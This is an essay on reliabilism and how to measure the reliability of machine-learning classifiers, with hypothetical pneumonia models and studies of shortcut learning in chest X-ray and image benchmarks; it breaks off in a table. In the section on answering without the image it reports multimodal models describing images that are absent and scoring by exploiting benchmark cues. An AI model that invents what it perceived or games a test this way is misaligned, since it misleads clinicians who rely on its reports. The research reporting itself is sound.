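### What a held-out test licenses

The marker model classified 95% of 1,000 particular films correctly. A reliabilist wants its true accuracy on the test distribution, which is the share it would get right if hospital A kept supplying films of the same kind indefinitely. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together let us infer the true accuracy from the test result. The model must be independent of the test films, so nobody may have used them to build it. The films must be independent draws from a single distribution, and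 there must be enough of them.

An inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding tells us how many are enough. Let p be the true accuracy and p̂ the accuracy observed on n test films. For any margin ε,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n).

With 1,000 films the margin is √(3.689 / 2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. The true accuracy on hospital A's distribution therefore lies between about 90.7% and 99.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many films. The inequality is cautious because it holds whatever the true accuracy is and however the model works. The usual textbook approximation, which uses the observed 95%, gives a margin of about 1.4 points.

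The confidence applies to the procedure rather than to any one test set. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. Once the developers have their 1,000 films, the set is either representative or not, and they know only that the procedure seldom produces a misleading one.

Grote and colleagues also warn that a developer can use a test set only once. A developer who tests both the marker model and the lung model on the same films and picks the winner has used it twice. If the two models are fixed in advance, the margin that covers both is only slightly wider, at 4.7 points instead of 4.3, and for twenty models it is 5.8. It can be much wider if the developer keeps redesigning the models in response to the test results. Dependence between films also widens the margin. If the 1,000 films came from 250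 patients, and the model always got a patient's four films all right or all wrong, there would in effect be 250 cases and a margin of 8.6 points.

None of this applies to hospital B, because the derivation assumes that the test films come from the same distribution as the films we want to know about, and hospital B's films come from a different one. Testing a million films from hospital A would shrink the margin to about 0.14 points, but the marker model would still be wrong on 40% of the films at hospital B.

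### A range that everyone can measure

The test distribution has advantages as the range of situations over which to measure reliability. Alston's formula, "situations like those we typically encounter", leaves open who "we" are and what is typical, whereas developers can say where their test films came from. Anyone with access to the films can then compute the reliability figure and its margin of error, so two people who disagree about whether a marker has anything to do with pneumonia will both get 95%. The verdict on the doctor's belief would stay the same when somebody thought of the category "going by this program at hospital B", though it changed under Olsson's rule. The choice is also principled in Conee and Feldman's sense, because the developers fix the source of the films before they know which ones the model will get right.

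The range is less definite than it looks, though, because a set of films belongs to many populations, just as a process token belongs to many types. The 1,000 films are a sample of hospital A's films, but also of the films its machines took in a certain year, and of films from hospitals that print markers. The films alone don't determine which population they represent, but a list does if the developers drew the films from it at random.

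Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can directly test the assumption of independent draws from one distribution, and they describe a case where it mattered. Researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for years to compare image classifiers. When another team later rebuilt it by copying the original collection procedure, successful models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The team attributed the drop to small differences in how the pictures were collected rather than to overuse of the old test set, because the gap was narrower for more recent models, whose developers had had longer to adapt to the old set. Apparently, even people who were trying to sample the same distribution again failed to do so.

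### When the test set contains the shortcut

The marker model scores 95% at hospital A and the lung model 90%, and a test on 10,000 films would leave little doubt that the marker model is better on that distribution. Because the developers split the films at random, the marker goes with pneumonia about as often in the test films as in the training films, so the test cannot reveal that a model relies on the marker.

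The marker model outscores the lung model because the marker and the disease agree on 950 of the 1,000 test films (475 with both and 475 with neither). The marker model gets all of these right and the other 50 wrong. Only those 50 films could reveal that it relies on the marker, and they make up a twentieth of the score. If the lung model is equally accurate on both groups, it gets 855 of the 950 and 45 of the 50 right, for a total of 900.

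The 95% is not trivial reliability in the strict sense, because the developers did not define the class as the films that the marker model gets right. They used whatever films hospital A supplied, including the 50 that the model gets wrong. The figure is also useful to a doctor at hospital A. If she believes the marker model, she will be right about 95 times in 100 as long as the hospital keeps printing markers the same way, and she would be right less often if she believed the lung model.

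But the figure is little evidence that the model recognises pneumonia, because any feature that predicts the label at hospital A can raise the figure, even one that has nothing to do with lungs. In a test set pooled from several hospitals, the hospital itself can be such a feature. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports an AUC of 0.861 for a rule that ranked films from two hospital systems only by how common pneumonia was in the system they came from. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the disease ranks above a randomly chosen film without it, so 0.5 is chance.

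### COVID-19 on chest films

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what they responded to (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

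Chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers had combined collections, and DeGrave and colleagues did the same. Their positive X-rays came from a public repository of 408 images, which its curators had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Their negative X-rays came from a repository of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers call this worst-case confounding.

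The networks did well on held-out films from the combined collection, but lost half of their predictive performance on films from Valencia in Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish films and expected a smaller drop, because those positives and negatives came from one region. These networks also did well on their own held-out films and badly on the other collection. Simpler models generalised no better. To check whether films were labelled positive on different criteria in the two collections, the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, but this did not help.

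To see what the networks used, the researchers mapped the image regions that most affected the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, or the edges of the picture. The researchers then edited films to confirm this. Swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative film raised the negative film's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive film's by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds, because the positive films tended to show shoulders there.

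This combined collection is a worse range of evaluation than hospital A. The marker model's 95% at least describes the beliefs of doctors at hospital A, but no doctor works with films drawn half from journal figures and half from one hospital's archive. The networks' score on held-out films was a well-defined frequency over a population that existed only in the researchers' files. A reliabilist who chose this range would therefore be assessing beliefs by their success in a setting where nobody forms them. Fortunately, few people seem to have formed beliefs by using these networks. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his university's computer science school, that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

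Later work suggests that the fault lay largely in how developers assembled the data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later films from the model's own source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. This performance is stable but modest, since at a fixed threshold the model detected only about half of the positive films. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether detectors that each respond to a single cue, such as image sharpness, could tell positive films from negative ones. Sharpness and contrast each distinguished them in COVIDx, the first open dataset that computer scientists had released, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though other cues might remain in those three. For chest films more generally, *Limitations of Public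 Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found strong results within each public collection and significantly weaker ones outside it.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses the COVID-19 case to argue that reliability is not enough for knowledge. He imagines a version of the network that is highly accurate in practice although it relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. A reliabilist should call beliefs based on it justified. Vandenburgh compares them to the belief that a bus company caused a crash, based on the fact that it runs 80% of the city's buses. That belief is probably true, but the evidence has no direct connection with the crash, so the believer does not know it and a court should keep inquiring. On this view, the marker model's 95% at hospital A could give a doctor justification without knowledge, which explains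 why many people are uneasy about the model even where it works. The argument does not defend the test distribution as the range over which to measure reliability, since Vandenburgh observes that accuracy in use often falls below accuracy on curated test data.

### Answering without the image

Recent tests of multimodal models (language models that also accept images) go further than moving a model to a new hospital. The benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that typically pair one or more medical images with a question and several possible answers, and researchers remove the images and ask the questions anyway.

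Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, with and without the images. They had clinicians pick out 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image, such as a bare "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five options.

| Questions | GPT-5 with image | GPT-5 without | Gemini 2.5 Pro with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro without |
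|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | 67.4% | 37.1% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of a shortcut, because the questions include a short case history and a good doctor could also reach many diagnoses from that alone. The last row is stronger evidence. Random guessing gives 20%, and Hoeffding's margin for 175 questions is about 10 points, so 37% is well above chance. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to 20% without the image and rose to 90.9% with it. The model had apparently been using associations between a question and its original options, possibly remembered from the web, where many benchmark questions are public. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it mostly declined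 to answer, as a doctor's assistant should.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. Some of this accuracy is luck, since a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The models' answers seldom mentioned that there was no image. They described one in detail, even giving the location of a stroke on a missing brain scan, and the researchers call such a description a mirage. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most kinds of question. Benchmark designers often use such tests to remove questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss many of them.

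Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest films, with the films removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, ReXVQA, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark's public test set has 40,826 questions, so Hoeffding's margin would be under two points, even allowing for about four questions sharing each film. If the test distribution is the right range, then someone who believes this model's answers has better justified beliefs about chest films than a radiologist who has looked at them. That conclusion is absurd as a view of radiology, even though the model does get more ReXVQA questions right.

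Training gives multimodal models little reason to avoid this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that the best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) than the best model overall, and that the gap is exactly the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the questions already reveal most of the answers, the gap is tiny, and more data from the same distribution will not separate the two models. In the paper's ten domains, at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of questions. Having the image raised accuracy by anywhere from about 1 point to 77 points, depending on the domain, so a single average over domains would hide whether the model was using the image in a given domain.

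One remedy is to filter the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. In a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and it does not estimate how often GPT-5.1 reads a microscope image correctly, because the filter also removes questions that the model would have got right by looking. A model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero. Defining the class by a classifier's successes makes its reliability trivial, and the filter instead defines the class by the classifier's failures. The researchers say that the filtered scores only serve to compare the models that took part in the filtering. The scores are informative for that purpose, since the ranking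 of the models changed on two of the three filtered benchmarks.

### What a benchmark score is valid for

Freiesleben and Zezulka sort out such cases with an idea from psychological testing. Validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a test's scores, not of the test itself. One such conclusion from an intelligence test is that a candidate will do well in a job, and each conclusion needs its own assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A the assumptions and I the inference.

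Inferring from the 1,000 test films how well the marker model will do on other films from hospital A requires only the three conditions behind Hoeffding's bound. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" for the inference that a model will do equally well on other data. This also requires that scores stay similar across the relevant alternatives, and the marker model's score does not stay similar at hospital B. For ImageNet, they conclude that the ranking of models carries over to other collections much better than the scores do. For the marker and lung models, even the ranking does not carry over, because the lung model scores higher at hospital B.

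A developer who says that the program "detects pneumonia" is making a further inference, from performance on benchmarks to ability at a task. For that inference to hold, the benchmark must capture what is essential to the task, represent its classes adequately and use a measure that reflects success at it. If the task is reading chest films, ReXVQA fails the first requirement, because a model can do very well on it without being given any films. Large samples and random splits don't fix this problem.

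This is a better guide to reading scores than treating 95% as a property of the program. But it does not give the reliabilist a rule, because the relevant alternatives depend on the scope of the intended inference, and whoever draws the inference chooses that scope. A reliabilist could avoid that choice by always measuring reliability only on the test distribution. But then a doctor who trusts the marker model at hospital B is exactly as justified as a colleague who trusts it at hospital A, although her beliefs will be false eight times as often. That verdict fails Conee and Feldman's requirement that verdicts be defensible.

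## Measuring reliability on the deployment population

If we measure reliability on the films for which people actually use the program, the doctors at the two hospitals get different verdicts. The marker model's reliability is 60% if only hospital B uses it and stays at 95% if only hospital A does.

This range also suits the purpose of a reliabilist theory. We ask whether a way of forming beliefs is reliable because we want to know how often the resulting beliefs are true. The deployment population consists of the occasions on which people use the program to form beliefs. A reliabilist who counts only actual use can therefore ignore the COVID-19 networks' high scores on their artificial mixture of films.

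### Situations of the kind we typically encounter

Alston settled on a similar range of situations, those that we typically encounter. He reasoned that if a process had to succeed in every possible situation, few human ways of forming beliefs would count as reliable, because someone could always fool a normal observer with realistic fakes, holograms or direct stimulation of the brain. We also call a thermometer reliable even though it would give a wrong reading on the sun. He admitted that "typical" has no sharp boundary and that the boundary can move as technology or culture changes, but he thought this looseness suited the concept.

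Alston treated reliability as a disposition, so on his formula an atlas can be reliable even if nobody opens it. A rate measured on the deployment population depends on actual use, so a program that nobody has bought has no rate. Alston also wanted the range to be varied enough to rule out other explanations of the results, just as a fair test of arithmetic needs both easy and hard problems. Hospital A has many films, but the marker and the disease agree on 950 out of 1,000 of them, so a model could succeed there by detecting either. On Alston's formula, films like hospital B's would count against the marker model even before hospital B bought it, as long as such hospitals are typical.

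### Which users count

Most programs have more than one user. If 80% of the films that the marker model classifies come from hospital A and 20% from hospital B, it classifies 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of them correctly. With the shares reversed, it classifies 67% correctly. The marker model beats the lung model's 90% only if more than about 86% of the films come from hospital A.

Pooling the two hospitals brings back the verdict that we wanted to avoid, since the doctors at both get the same 88%.

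Measuring reliability on the deployment population also makes justification depend on sales. Suppose that a justified belief must come from a process that is right at least 90% of the time, and that hospital A runs 1,000 films a month. The marker model meets this standard as long as hospitals like B run no more than 166 films a month in total. If the maker sells the program to another such hospital and the total rises above 166, a doctor at hospital A loses her justification for a belief about a film, though nothing has changed at her hospital.

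As a reliabilist may point out, justification in Goldman's theory already depends on facts the believer doesn't know about. But those facts concern how well her own way of forming beliefs works, and sales elsewhere don't affect how often the program is right about her patients. Alston's dispositional view offers a way out, which is to weight the two kinds of hospital by how common they are instead of by how many copies each has bought. If one hospital in ten resembles A and the rest resemble B, the marker model's rate is 63.5% whoever buys it. The doctor at hospital A is then unjustified from the start, even though her beliefs are true 95% of the time, and opening a few hundred hospitals like hers would change that.

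The most natural answer is to count only the films at the believer's own hospital, which gives 95% at one hospital and 60% at the other. But we then need a reason to stop at the hospital rather than narrow the count to a ward, a doctor or a subgroup of patients. The use a maker declares to regulators is another possible boundary, but it may not exactly match either hospital.

### Changes over time

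The films at a single hospital also change. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, whose early symptoms often lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A program that relied on those symptoms would have become less accurate even though nobody had changed it.

Suppose hospital A replaces its X-ray machines on 1 July, and the new ones print no markers. The marker model then always outputs "no pneumonia", which is right for 500 films in 1,000. If the hospital takes equal numbers of films in each half of the year, the model's accuracy for the whole year is 72.5%. Using the yearly figure for a belief formed in March makes the belief's justification depend on the replacement in July. Counting only the films up to the moment of the belief would give a belief formed on 2 July almost the full 95%, even though the model has just become useless.

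Using a program sometimes changes the cases it receives, which researchers call performativity. Grote and colleagues mention epidemiological models, which inform decisions about lockdowns, and financial models, which can shape markets. The marker model could also change the cases it receives. Suppose that hospital A moves every patient with a "pneumonia" output to a ward whose X-ray machine prints the marker on every film. Of the 500 patients on the ward, 475 had pneumonia when they arrived. A week later, 400 of these have recovered, and all 500 patients are X-rayed again. The marker model outputs "pneumonia" for everyone and is right for the 75 who are still ill, or 15%. The lung model would classify 90% of them correctly. No test set collected beforehand could have included these follow-up films, since they carry the marker only because the program was used.

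### Where the process begins

To notice such changes, a hospital has to compare the program's outputs with diagnoses from another source. If a doctor who always believes the program instead compared each output with her own resulting belief, she would find 1,000 agreements on 1,000 films, even at hospital B, where 400 of the outputs are wrong. Philosophers call establishing a source's reliability merely by trusting it "bootstrapping", and it is the main example in *The Temporal Generality Problem* (Weatherson 2012).

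The problem in Weatherson's title concerns the length of processes, not drift. Before we can choose a type, we have to identify the token process that led to the belief, and several overlapping processes of different lengths may have led to it. Weatherson compares this to a journey from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. Someone who finds his way easily around Manhattan on foot but often gets to the airport late has used a reliable process for the last few blocks and a less reliable one for the whole journey. There is no answer to whether his arrival, as such, resulted from a reliable process.

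The doctor's belief at hospital B has the same structure. A process that starts when a film enters the marker model leads to a true belief 60% of the time, but one that starts when the word "pneumonia" is already on the screen does so 14% of the time.

Weatherson thinks that we can often deal with this by choosing the right type for the last step. Suppose someone believes an astrologer's prediction that Napoleon will win the 2013 presidential election, and deduces that there will be an election in 2013. Deduction is normally reliable, but this step belongs to the type "drawing obvious consequences from a belief formed by an unreliable process", which is unreliable. Similarly, the type for the doctor's last step could be "believing the output of an unreliable program".

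Bootstrapping is harder to deal with. If a program is in fact highly reliable, a doctor who doesn't know this can read an output, believe it, and conclude that the program was right on that occasion. Each step looks reliable. Weatherson agrees with the philosopher Hilary Kornblith that the whole chain is unreliable, since it amounts to finding out whether a machine is accurate by trusting it. But then her conclusion results from both a reliable last step and an unreliable longer process, so reliabilism implies that it is both justified and unjustified.

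A reliabilist who counts only actual use cannot easily agree with Kornblith. At hospital A, the belief that the marker model was right about a film is true whenever the output is correct, so the whole chain leads to a true belief 95% of the time. The chain would be unreliable only if we also counted occasions on which people "check" worse programs in the same way, and those lie outside the marker model's deployment population.

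### Accuracy when the disease is rare

Even after we settle whose films count and over what period, the share of true beliefs can be misleading. At hospital B, a program that outputs "no pneumonia" for every film is correct for 900 of 1,000 patients. Its accuracy equals the lung model's and is 30 percentage points higher than the marker model's. A doctor who relied on this program would have mostly true beliefs, but the program would have contributed nothing to them, and she would miss every case of pneumonia.

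Medical researchers therefore report the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive outputs that are correct. With π, s and t as in the formula for accuracy (the share of films with pneumonia, and the shares of films with and without it that a model labels correctly), the positive predictive value is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − t)).

It depends heavily on π, which is called the prevalence of the disease. For the lung model, s and t are both 0.9 everywhere, so only the prevalence varies:

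| Prevalence of pneumonia | Lung model: accuracy | Lung model: "pneumonia" outputs that are correct | Accuracy of always saying "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (hospital A) | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% (hospital B) | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 99% |

A low positive predictive value at a new hospital is therefore not evidence that a model uses a shortcut, since the lung model uses none. The marker model's value is 14% at hospital B both because pneumonia is rarer there and because the marker is a much weaker sign of it. A "pneumonia" output there raises the probability of pneumonia only from 10% to 14%.

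### Three hospital systems

In 2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* compared hospitals using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana University network. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

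Networks trained at one site usually did somewhat worse at another. A network trained on Mount Sinai films had an AUC of 0.802 on new films from Mount Sinai, 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH films had an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set from those two sites, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two sites taken separately, and 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled AUC was higher because recognising the hospital helps to rank films from a pooled set, and a separate network recognised the hospital for more than 99.9% of the films from those two sites. A program's AUC over all its users can therefore exceed its AUC at every hospital that uses it. This cannot happen with accuracy at a fixed threshold, because pooled accuracy always lies between the accuracies at the individual sites.

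The researchers then deliberately varied the prevalence at each site. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training sites. Every group had an overall prevalence of 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the sites. They trained a network on each group and tested it on held-out films from the same mixture and on films from Indiana.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC on the same mixture | AUC in Indiana |
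|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the networks did better on their own mixture and worse in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers changed little else between the groups.

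The positive predictive values fell much further than the AUCs. The researchers set each threshold so that a network would catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases at the site, as a screening program might. Positive outputs from the Mount Sinai network were then right 48% of the time at Mount Sinai and about 1% of the time in Indiana. The difference in prevalence explains most of this drop. Even if the network had kept its Mount Sinai detection and false alarm rates, its positive predictive value in Indiana would have been about 1.7%, according to the formula.

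The Indiana figures are also uncertain, because only 39 of the 3,807 films there showed pneumonia. Hoeffding's margin for the share of these cases that a network detects is about 22 points. Reducing it to 4.3 points would take 1,000 cases and therefore nearly 100,000 films. When a disease is rare, measuring reliability on the deployment population therefore requires a very large sample. Labelling may also have exaggerated the differences between sites, since films at Mount Sinai were labelled positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

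Pooling can also mislead within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Moving the machines between departments could therefore change the accuracy of a program that had learned to recognise them.

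### Does test accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Measuring accuracy at every hospital takes many films and reliable diagnoses, so it would help to predict accuracy in deployment from the test score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this is often possible. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data from its own source with its accuracy on data from another source. They plotted one accuracy against the other on axes stretched at both ends, so that a step from 98% to 99% covers much more distance than one from 50% to 51%. The points lay close to a straight line. For 219 models tested on the original ImageNet photographs and on the rebuilt collection, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on later years and on the worst-performing region, it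 accounted for 98.4%.

When models fall along such a line, their accuracy may drop on new data, but the drop is predictable, and a model that does better on the test usually does better elsewhere. The marker and lung models are an exception, since their ranking reverses at hospital B. Miller and colleagues found other exceptions, including one that closely resembles our example. The models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in their training data, and the hospitals differed in how they stained and scanned the tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on the test set ranged from about 50%, which is chance on this task, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

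Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the lines result from the choice of benchmarks. The lines seem to show that improving a model's test score rarely harms its accuracy elsewhere, as it often should if shortcuts were common. But a second dataset can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut's relation to the label changes in a way that hurts the models that use it. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which this happens and show that the line then disappears. They found that most leading benchmarks still show the line, and concluded that most are unsuitable for testing whether models resist shortcuts.

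This is a convincing argument against reading the lines as evidence that shortcuts are harmless, but it doesn't show how often real hospitals differ in the damaging way. Alston's formula concerns what typically happens, and we can't learn that from benchmarks selected because they break the line or from benchmarks that happen to preserve it.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest films to tell films with an abnormal finding from films without one, and tested them on 71,433 films from a fifth collection. Over all these films, the models' accuracy on the training collections had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the new one. The researchers then searched for films on which the relation reversed and found 55,000, 77% of the total,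 with a correlation of −0.60. Models that were more accurate on the training collections tended to do worse on that subset. Models that were better overall also did worse on some groups of patients, including those with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

Because a search for a reversal could find one by luck, the researchers chose the films using some of the models and checked the result on others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the films that models most often got wrong showed hardly any correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The size of the reversed subset varied widely between benchmarks, and in one collection of photographs and drawings it was about 6% of the images. The correlations don't measure how much accuracy the better models lost, which could be small. Still, a hospital that used the overall correlation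 to choose a program might choose the wrong one for most of its patients.

Noisy labels may contribute to such reversals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simple linear classifier that noise in the data, together with features irrelevant to the label, can be enough to make accuracy elsewhere fall as test accuracy rises. This may matter for chest films, because developers often extract the labels from radiologists' reports by computer. Test scores can also be a poor guide to choosing among models that developers have corrected for a known cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares corrected models on a dataset called Follicles. When the researchers used the true labels for the cue, the models with the best validation scores still did better on the test set on average, but when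 an automatic method had supplied the labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

### Cues that work wherever the program is used

Even if a hospital has accurate reliability figures for its own patients, a program may owe its success to a cue that accompanies the disease throughout the deployment population. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo describes a model that was trained to recognise the condition and learned to rely on the drain.

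Suppose that 80 of every 100 X-rays with a collapsed lung show a drain. A program that detects only drains finds 80% of the cases, and it may do so at every hospital, since doctors everywhere treat the condition the same way. The 20 cases it misses are untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful. Their X-rays belong to the deployment population, but there are too few of them to lower the overall figure much. If a cue matched the disease on every X-ray in actual use, relying on it would not lower the figure at all.

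## Measuring reliability on all plausible inputs

A classifier may rely on a cue, such as a chest drain, that matches the disease on every X-ray in actual use. A reliabilist can count this against the classifier only if they also measure its reliability on X-rays that nobody takes, such as one of a patient before the drain went in. The set of plausible inputs includes these X-rays because it contains everything that someone could reasonably give the classifier.

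### Success by luck

The main argument for a wide range is that a process seems to work by luck if it works only where a cue happens to hold. The marker model is right 95% of the time at hospital A because the marker happens to go with pneumonia there. Neither the doctor nor the program maintains that link, and a new X-ray machine would end it. As Grote and colleagues report, Vandenburgh thinks that a model yields knowledge only if it also predicts accurately in counterfactual scenarios, situations that could have arisen but did not. A reliabilist could require the same for justification by including those scenarios in the range. Some reliabilists go further and include cases in very different possible worlds.

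The wide range gives the marker model a much lower figure. Suppose the marker is independent of the disease, so that it appears on the same share m of films with and without pneumonia. In the formula for accuracy, πs + (1 − π)t, we then have s = m and t = 1 − m. If half the films show pneumonia, the accuracy is

0.5m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.5.

The m cancels, so however common the marker is, the marker model is right on exactly 50% of the films, which is no better than chance. The lung model is still right 90% of the time.

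The result depends on half the patients being ill. If 10% have pneumonia, the marker model's accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8m, which is 90% when no film carries the marker and 10% when every film does. We can remove this dependence by counting every film twice, once with the marker painted in and once with it painted out. The marker model gives opposite outputs for the two copies, so it is right about one of them and scores 50% on any set of films.

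A model can be reliable on only a narrow range of inputs without being reliable by luck alone. Suppose hospital A sends its most feverish patients to one machine, and only that machine prints the marker. The link between marker and disease then has a cause that could last for years, so the doctor who benefits from it isn't simply lucky. The marker model would still score 50% on the doubled films.

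### An argument against counting every input

In 2023, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman argued that reliabilists should not count all possible inputs. He considered a user who believes whatever a program outputs and cannot check the input. His argument has four steps:

1. The user's process type is believing the output of this program, which covers every input the program could receive.
2. If we count every possible input, nearly every classifier is unreliable.
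3. Some beliefs that people base on classifiers are justified.
4. So, if reliabilism is true, we must count a smaller range.

The conclusion follows from the other steps and doesn't depend on Buijsman's choice of a smaller range, limited to cases similar to the one at hand. Comesaña's, Olsson's and Lyons's rules support the broad type, since they all put the doctor's beliefs about very different films into one type.

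Classifiers are trivially unreliable if "every possible input" means every possible image. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, use the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours. There are about 10^7,398 possible images of this kind, and almost all of them look like static. A classifier that must choose one of the ten classes is wrong about all the static, so its success rate is practically zero even if it never mistakes a real photograph. Adding an eleventh output, "none of these", does not help, because a program that always gave that output would then be right almost 100% of the time.

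Nobody needs to defend that range, since static is not a plausible input for a program that classifies photographs. But Buijsman also thinks that classifiers can fail badly on realistic images. An attacker can often make a classifier err by changing an image so slightly that people don't notice. He also cites failures on objects in unusual poses and on unaltered photographs.

### Unusual poses and misleading photographs

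Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier with 1,000 classes, on pictures made from the best 30 of about 100 detailed computer models. All 30 showed familiar objects from road traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. The classifier correctly identified the object in 83.23% of the pictures taken from ordinary angles. The researchers then chose poses at random, giving every angle of rotation the same probability and placing the object anywhere in the frame, sometimes far from the camera. For the median object, the classifier was correct on only 3.09% of these pictures. Rotating an object by about ten degrees could be enough to cause an error.

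These results show that the classifier recognised objects only in a small range of poses, but the 3% depends on how the researchers sampled the poses. An upside-down school bus counted as much as an upright one, although drivers see far more upright buses. If we take 3.09% as the average accuracy on random poses and suppose they make up 5% of inputs, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 83.23% + 0.05 × 3.09%, or about 79%. If they make up half, it is about 43%.

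Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected ordinary photographs that mislead classifiers. They chose 200 ImageNet classes and downloaded many photographs of each from the web. They ran two versions of a standard network, ResNet-50, and deleted every photograph that either version classified correctly or for which either gave the right class more than 15% confidence. From the rest, they picked 7,500 clear photographs by hand. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used in the selection, classified roughly 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and the researchers estimated that people get about 90% right on the difficult ones.

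Some of the errors seem to come from shortcuts. Networks tended to associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Networks that the researchers had not used to select the photographs also failed on them, so the photographs reveal weaknesses that many classifiers shared.

As with the filtered medical benchmarks, the 2% score comes from a class of photographs that the researchers defined by a classifier's failures, so it does not measure how often classifiers fail on plausible photographs. For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter removed 89% of them, leaving 8,925, and the researchers used 80 of those.

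### Newer models on similar tests

Both experiments used networks that are now old. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people, image classifiers and multimodal models on computer-drawn objects, upright and rotated. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Upright | Rotated |
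|---|---|---|
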